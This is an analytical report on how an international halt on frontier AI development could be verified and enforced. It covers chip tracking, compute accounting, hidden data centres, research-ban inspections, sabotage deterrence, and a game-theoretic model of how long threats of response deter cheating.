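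Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict some kinds of research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, and a legal challenge to such controls also ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

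These examples show that a government can restrict research, but restricting AI research would be harder. American nuclear weapons research began in secret under government control, whereas companies and universities have published AI methods for years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. A ban could probably stop most open work by companies and universities, which would slow progress considerably. It would be much less likely to stop a small group working quietly with ideas that are already public.

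### Would a halt give too much power to those who run it?

The Council would have great power over other countries. It could limit the world's production of AI chips and change the agreement without their consent. The draft also allows for chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance, which would give it considerable leverage as economies came to depend on AI. Because the Council can act only by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use these powers against the other, but its voting rules would not protect a third country if the two agreed to act against it.

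Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody stops it, and that between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards against abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative is a race to a controllable superintelligence, but less so if governments could instead slow development or require testing, which would need less power over researchers and chips.

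The blogger tetraspace worries in *Alignment to Evil* that, because governments would set the terms, authoritarians could take over the project that builds superintelligence when the halt ends. The same post argues that a ruler who fires people for bringing bad news is unlikely to solve a problem as precise as alignment. But the halt is supposed to last until researchers have solved alignment, and by then a ruler might only need to take over their work.

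In November 2025, Scher and colleagues promised to consider the threat of authoritarianism in a later post, but MIRI's list of the team's posts still had none on the subject in September 2026. The draft could better protect smaller countries by giving them seats on the Council and requiring a larger majority of members to approve any amendment that increased its powers. These changes would slow the Council down, but the head of the technical body could still use the draft's emergency power to tighten the training limits quickly.

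## How could each party check that the others comply?

Researchers who study how to verify an agreement on frontier AI usually start with chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the large data centres that house the chips are easier to monitor than algorithms or data.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed roughly a hundred methods that the United States and China could use to check on each other. They assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors. They wanted verification to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a run that normally takes three months would take more than 25 years. Methods that fall well short of this goal may still be useful in combination.

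*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work on chips into three tasks. Governments must prevent anyone from acquiring new chips outside the control regime, detect the chips that are already outside it, and make sure that chips inside it aren't used for prohibited work. If an agreement also restricts research, governments must check for that separately, because some research needs very few chips.

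### How many AI chips are there, and where?

Each government would first declare its AI data centres and list who owns the chips in them. Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the identifiers of a random sample with the list. Cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from moving chips out unnoticed. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up the list and the counts in under a year, and joint monitoring of the exits in under two.

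The first count would be the hardest, because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million missing.

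Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. AI Frontiers argues that audits of the main suppliers would let the United States and China confidently measure how many chips exist. That may be true of the total, but a million missing chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

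New chips are much easier to track. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. They consider only technical feasibility, and China would still have to agree to close a factory it had built to escape American export controls.

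Parties could also check where each other's chips are by having a trusted server send each chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and it is unclear whether existing chips protect their keys well enough against a government. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable system would take two to four years.

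American officials could test verification methods on exported chips first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export controls as a testing ground for later AI agreements, and lists methods including location checks and video inspections of data centres. These methods would only detect a violation, so somebody would still have to act on it.

### What are declared data centres doing?

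On a single chip, training a model looks much like running one, because both consist of basic arithmetic. This makes it hard for an operator to prove that its chips did no prohibited training. With an approach called compute accounting, the operator can instead account for what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

A lower cap on training compute requires operators to account for more of their chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies about 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least 92% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, which raises the share to more than 99.9%.

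Inspectors can gather some of the evidence without new technology, by confirming that chips are switched off or by reading the code they run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could start on-site inspections now, but these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It is not yet feasible to carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

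Partial re-running would let inspectors check declared training without reading the code. During training, the operator would save the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and settings for each stage. Inspectors would choose some stages to check. A data centre that both countries trusted would load the weights from the start of each chosen stage, repeat the training and compare the result with the weights the operator had saved at the end of that stage. The inspectors would learn only whether the two matched.

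Inspectors could check a random sample of the operator's records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k at random, they will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand.

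The hard part is building a data centre that both governments trust with their code. Repeating a calculation on AI chips also doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Even an honest record can be incomplete, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25, and inspectors would need to know that the extra operations weren't part of something else.

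A quicker method would restrict how much data groups of chips can exchange. Training a large model normally involves thousands of chips constantly sending one another large updates, whereas a chatbot only needs to send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do this within a year, using existing equipment and without seeing any code.

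Communication limits would hamper permitted work with images and video. The training that now matters most is reinforcement learning, which needs less communication because it consists largely of running the model. The limits might not slow it much, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*.

Inspectors could also measure the electric current that each chip draws. They would first record it while the operator did permitted work, then leave a sensor in place and investigate any change in the pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip with about 23 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson inserted into permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

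This worked because no hidden training was running during the first recording. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and show no sign of a fault. Inspectors could catch some of these failures by running a known training job to test whether the monitor detects it. Kimpson didn't try the method against an operator who adapted to the monitor, or on more than one chip.

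The most ambitious proposals would put a secure processor on or beside each AI chip. In one version, the two would share a sealed case that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could record what the chip did, limit which other chips it communicated with, or stop it when a licence ran out. Each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't built a secret weakness into the processor or the case.

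| Method | What inspectors would learn | Time needed, as Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Where declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one large model together | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Whether insiders know of a violation | Under 1 year |
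| Power and network patterns | Whether chips are still doing approved work | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by response time | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared training really happened | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors on or beside chips | What a chip is doing, with the power to restrict it | 2–5 years |

These estimates assumed strong political support, which governments have not provided. Scher and Thiergart predicted that power monitoring could be ready in under two years. Kimpson's experiment came out two years after that prediction, and Kimpson found no earlier test of this version of the method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, but only with serious effort. For one scheme, that effort includes installing special hardware.

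Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared data centres, because inspectors could have the power cut to any chips they couldn't monitor. Cutting the power would reliably stop prohibited training, but it would also stop everything else the chips were doing, so a government that relied on them for business or defence might refuse.

### Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

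Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail here first. They look for each method's "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which the method stops working.

Satellite images can reveal large clusters. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches for data centres in satellite images, and it found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Satellite detection therefore fails below around 10,000 H100s. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with training times at 40% utilisation.

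| Size of hidden cluster | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Very large, and difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 H100s | Unusual cooling equipment for its size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

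A stricter cap on training compute is harder to verify because smaller clusters can break it. A cluster too small for satellites to recognise would need at least ten months to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 in a month. Verification also becomes harder if governments keep lowering the cap to offset better algorithms. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors must find become ten times smaller in about two years.

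Satellites alone would also fall far short of Scher and Thiergart's aim. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in three and a half months, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take only ten times as long, nearly three years. To make the run take 100 times as long, inspectors would have to find every hidden cluster above about 1,000 H100s.

Electricity records would also be less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but metal smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate.

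Building permits, sales records, spies and whistleblowers might reveal some of what satellites miss, although a smaller site leaves fewer records and employs fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceivably hide a data centre containing 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They relied only on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Once inspectors track all new chips, a secret data centre can contain only chips that were already missing when tracking began. Governments therefore have good reason to start tracking before they agree on any limit, since every month of untracked production adds to the number of chips that could be missing.

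### Is anyone still doing prohibited research?

Many new ideas in AI need very little equipment to test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so chip inspections could miss much of this work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

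Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, 12 cover organisations that have declared themselves, and five check how declared chips are used. The other three would keep people from building or obtaining the models, algorithms and data that would help with prohibited research.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

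Inspectors could also interview researchers, and search buildings and computers with a warrant from an international judge. Scher thinks whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work would be straightforward to set up. Another simple measure would be to require several employees from different parts of a company to regularly sign statements that the company is doing no prohibited research, though Scher doubts this would stop a very competent violator.

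For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and alert inspectors only to possible violations. Similar software would check whether anyone was using an existing model to do prohibited research. Some companies already use AI to review code for bugs, but under a treaty the AI would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would have to know that it had been given all the code.

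Scher also gives high priority to reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips. If a secret project discovered a better algorithm, its researchers would probably want to use it in a large data centre, where inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method. Inspectors would still miss a project that did both its research and its training in secret.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research. Today a secret project needs computing power and skilled people, who may reveal it. If AI agents replaced most of those people, fewer humans would know about the project, and agents are harder to find than researchers. Whistleblowers are therefore probably a better safeguard now than they will be in a few years.

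Scher guesses that even an imperfectly verified ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The pace of the remaining research would depend greatly on who was doing it. A few isolated academics would make slow progress, but a well-funded government project might progress faster.

The same measures could give governments new ways to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Scher thinks that whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, but that some of the other measures would need extremely careful safeguards. For instance, an agreement could restrict who may see the data from monitoring software on researchers' computers, and for what purpose.

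### How much checking would each kind of limit need?

Mandatory testing needs the least verification. Inspectors must know that the model they tested is the one the company uses, and that the company isn't secretly using a stronger one. To check the first, they could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip would compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test and again during use. If anyone had changed the model, the fingerprints would differ.

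Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one to four years to develop. Until then, inspectors could watch the tests in person. A secret, stronger model would be harder to detect. Its effects might be visible if a country used it throughout the economy, but not if a company used it only for AI research.

Pacing requires inspectors to continuously monitor what companies do with their models. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and could question employees and use AI agents to search the files. Inspections could start without any new technology, and inspectors with this much access could probably tell whether a company was using a new model for research before its waiting period ended.

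A compute cap requires inspectors to know less about each company's work, because they only need to establish how large a training run was. But they would have to inspect far more than the leading companies, since a cap of 10^24 FLOP would apply to cloud providers, universities, military sites and any other place with a few hundred advanced chips. Checking compliance also depends heavily on finding undeclared chips.

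A research ban would need most of these measures. Inspectors would also have to watch individual researchers, judge whether an experiment used a forbidden idea, and monitor what people asked existing models to do. If governments could not verify a ban, they could still agree on testing or pacing, because inspectors could already do much of the checking those agreements require.

### Can inspectors do this without learning secrets?

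Inspectors who can read a company's code may learn how to copy its models, and those who enter a military data centre may learn what the armed forces use AI for. However, AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already obtain most companies' trade secrets, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and because spies and hackers can steal the rest.

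This is a fair point about training methods, but it probably understates how much a country would lose by allowing inspections. An inspector with a right to read everything would get the same information sooner and more reliably than a thief would. An American government that restricts chip exports to stay ahead of China would give up part of its lead by agreeing to this.

As a simple precaution, Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other computing, so that inspectors have no reason to see either. They also suggest that inspectors could live on site and have little contact with their own country, which would make it harder to pass on secrets, though inspectors would still remember what they had seen after returning home.

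Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would give inspectors evidence about a data centre's work without showing them the data. It would sit on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and record a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the original data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check whether the data fitted the operator's declared work, without showing the data to the inspectors.

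The operator couldn't alter its records afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The operator could also see everything the device sent to the inspectors, since a simple optical splitter would give it a copy. As a result, neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the device would detect only results that left through the cables. Somebody would still have to build the secure facility, and inspectors would have to guard against other ways of getting information out of the data centre.

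Chinese researchers are also interested in such methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong says that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is mathematically possible, but the proof is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's AI chips could withstand attack by a determined government.

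Governments can make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. If they needed an agreement next year, they would have to show foreign inspectors a great deal, but after a few years of research they might be able to reveal much less. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. If their engineers designed a device together, each side could check it for hidden weaknesses before agreeing to install it.

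## What happens when a party cheats, and how long can the threat of a response deter it?

Specialists call it a breakout when a government secretly advances its AI while claiming to comply with an agreement. The other parties then have limited time to respond before its lead becomes decisive. The agreement can deter cheating only if they could respond effectively in that time and the cheater believes they would.

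### Possible responses, from consultation to force

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The suspected country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials may search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

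If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a country must try milder measures before taking Protective Actions. It must keep its action proportionate, publish a statement of what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate.

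| Response | What it could achieve | Main weakness against a major power |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and inspection | Clear up a misunderstanding or confirm a violation | The suspect may refuse or delay |
| Sanctions | Make cheating expensive | They work slowly and also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Cutting off chips | Limit the growth of the cheater's computing power | The cheater keeps the chips it has |
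| Resuming development | Stop the cheater from gaining a decisive lead | The race begins again |
| Sabotage | Delay the secret project | The cheater can repair the damage and retaliate |
| Military force | Destroy data centres | It could start a war between nuclear powers |

The formal steps would probably fail against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because each would have a veto in the Council and could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. Protective Actions need no prior vote, so if one of the two cheated and refused to explain, the other could impose its own sanctions, sabotage the project or attack it, but could not get an official ruling first. Negotiators could partly fix this by letting either country demand an inspection without the other's consent, up to the yearly limit.

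Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Protective Actions. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the United States led a bombing campaign against Iraq's weapons programmes in 1998, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments will use sabotage and force to stop a weapons programme. But the targets were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so the cases are little evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

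Governments could also prepare a faster way to cut off access to chips. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Scher and colleagues mention these options but do not require them in the draft. Unlike export controls, these measures would affect chips that a cheater already owned, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

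The draft's penalties do not include resuming development, because MIRI thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who built it. Scher and colleagues still accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, so the rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, and that this prospect would deter any state from trying to gain such control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with covert sabotage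 and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The main red line would be fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors.

MIRI thinks something like this may be the default if governments do nothing else. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it, and critics doubt that either condition would hold.

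It is difficult to see when a rival has crossed a line because automation arrives gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on some research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, and no single month in between was an obvious moment for a rival to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a government would first have to know that its rival had crossed a line that the government could not yet monitor.

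Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last undamaged one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Iskander Rehman and others at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it has little to lose by going ahead with it.

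Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. They also think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can deter too. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

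The example answers the objection about vagueness but not the one about observation. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company could automate its research with no visible sign outside its offices.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which other countries can monitor. A compute cap would set such a line, and inspections would show whether anyone had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification, which they expect states to accept once they fear sabotage. The threat of sabotage therefore looks more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one.

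The threat of a response may not deter cheating for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI could improve surveillance and computer security until covert sabotage became infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### When would cheating pay?

Resuming development is a less violent threat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long it could deter cheating. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. Each can comply or secretly keep developing. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it can resume its own development.

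In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless only one develops AI, in which case that country gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A country's payoff is the value it would have multiplied by its chance of surviving, minus 0.8 if it develops AI or 0.2 if it pauses, which gives four possible payoffs.

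| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

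Monitoring can change this. Suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window lasts w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw), and the cheater then gets 3.2. If they do find it, the rival resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0. Resuming is a credible threat, because the rival would also rather have 1.0 than wait for 0.6. Cheating doesn't pay if its average result is no better than complying:

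3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number the temptation to break out. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the countries need at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monthly rate of findings. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. At the start, they need less monitoring than that, so an agreement is possible. It isn't guaranteed, because both will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

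Deterrence requires surprisingly little monitoring. A 32% risk of discovery within the window is enough, because discovery would leave a cheater 1.5 worse off than complying, while success would leave it only 0.7 better off. But a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they would pay for. This deterrence isn't good enough for a government that thinks a single breakout could lead to extinction. It also relies on the other government weighing its chances correctly.

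### Why the threat gets weaker

In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's early progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same. But both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and needs much less time to catch up.

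| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though inspectors could still deter cheating. They start to prefer racing 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls to 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months.

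The date depends heavily on what Gan assumes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
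| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never possible |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Matched safety research also helps by making cooperation safer. Gan estimates that it would reduce the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applied to the 10% risk in the payoffs, this raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

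If the leader needed two months to restart in response to cheating, the agreement would last eight months less. To make its threat believable, a country would have to keep its researchers, data centres and plans ready throughout the pause, which would make its rival suspicious.

The window shrinks only as computing power grows, so limiting chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, would address the problem more directly. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that keeping the chips for existing AI was a better tradeoff.

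The leader can also lengthen the window by slowing its rival. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough proxy for hardware restrictions, extends it to 13.5 months. If these figures are roughly right, protecting algorithms from theft deserves at least as much attention as controlling chips.

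The results for similar countries are the most worrying for a real agreement. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. That seems low for China, which has about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. If China depends less on American ideas than Gan assumes, the agreement would fail sooner. Its last month falls from 18.9 to 2.5 when the follower gets only 41% of its early progress from the leader. Cheaper monitoring would help most here. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start even with a follower that had as much computing power as the leader.

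Even the main example's 18.9 months is far too short for some proposals. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long.

### How much danger would a pause remove?

Gan also simulates the chance of catastrophe while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. If both countries race, the chance is 80%. A 12-month mutual pause reduces it to 27%, because both continue their safety research, and a 24-month mutual pause reduces it to 7%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, almost as much as a mutual one. But if the leader paused any longer, the follower would overtake it, so the main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer.

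These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which judges that unrestrained development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by stopping the other's project. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race, because the second country carries on to the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. A pause would therefore help much less if each country continued its own project afterwards.

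The payoffs are just as uncertain. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and the risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are much lower than those in the simulation. If a race carried an 80% risk, resuming development would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the honest country, while waiting would be worth at least zero. The honest country would then prefer to let the rival win, so its threat to resume would not deter anyone.

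With the simulated risks, Gan finds that an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly but before the response window becomes too short. If unrestrained development carried a 25% risk instead, the threat would be believable from the start, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost immediately. The direction of Gan's results is more reliable than the dates.

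Gan may also count breakouts as successful too readily, because the model treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen level. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best scientists, in month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm, such as by disabling the leader's data centres. In other respects, the model may make an agreement look better than it would be, since inspectors never raise a false alarm and the secrets they might learn aren't counted among the drawbacks of monitoring.

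The honest country could respond less drastically by keeping some limits on itself, but Gan's results suggest that it should choose them carefully. If the follower is racing, a rule that makes the leader use older models for its research raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, and a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is very capable and dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the first rule, though it is much easier to change than a treaty if a rival starts to catch up.

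### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI at all?

All these responses depend on governments still being able to stop a dangerous project if they find one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups. AI chips could spread too widely to track. Better algorithms could make compute limits useless. Somebody could build a model so dangerous that just running it, or using it to develop a successor, could lead to catastrophe. Or politics could prevent action, for example because people had come to depend on AI, companies had become too influential, or the United States and China were at war.

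Barnett classifies each problem by how easily governments could reverse it. A refusal to accept inspections and a lack of will to enforce an agreement are both reversible. The spread of untracked chips would be difficult to undo, and progress in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible.

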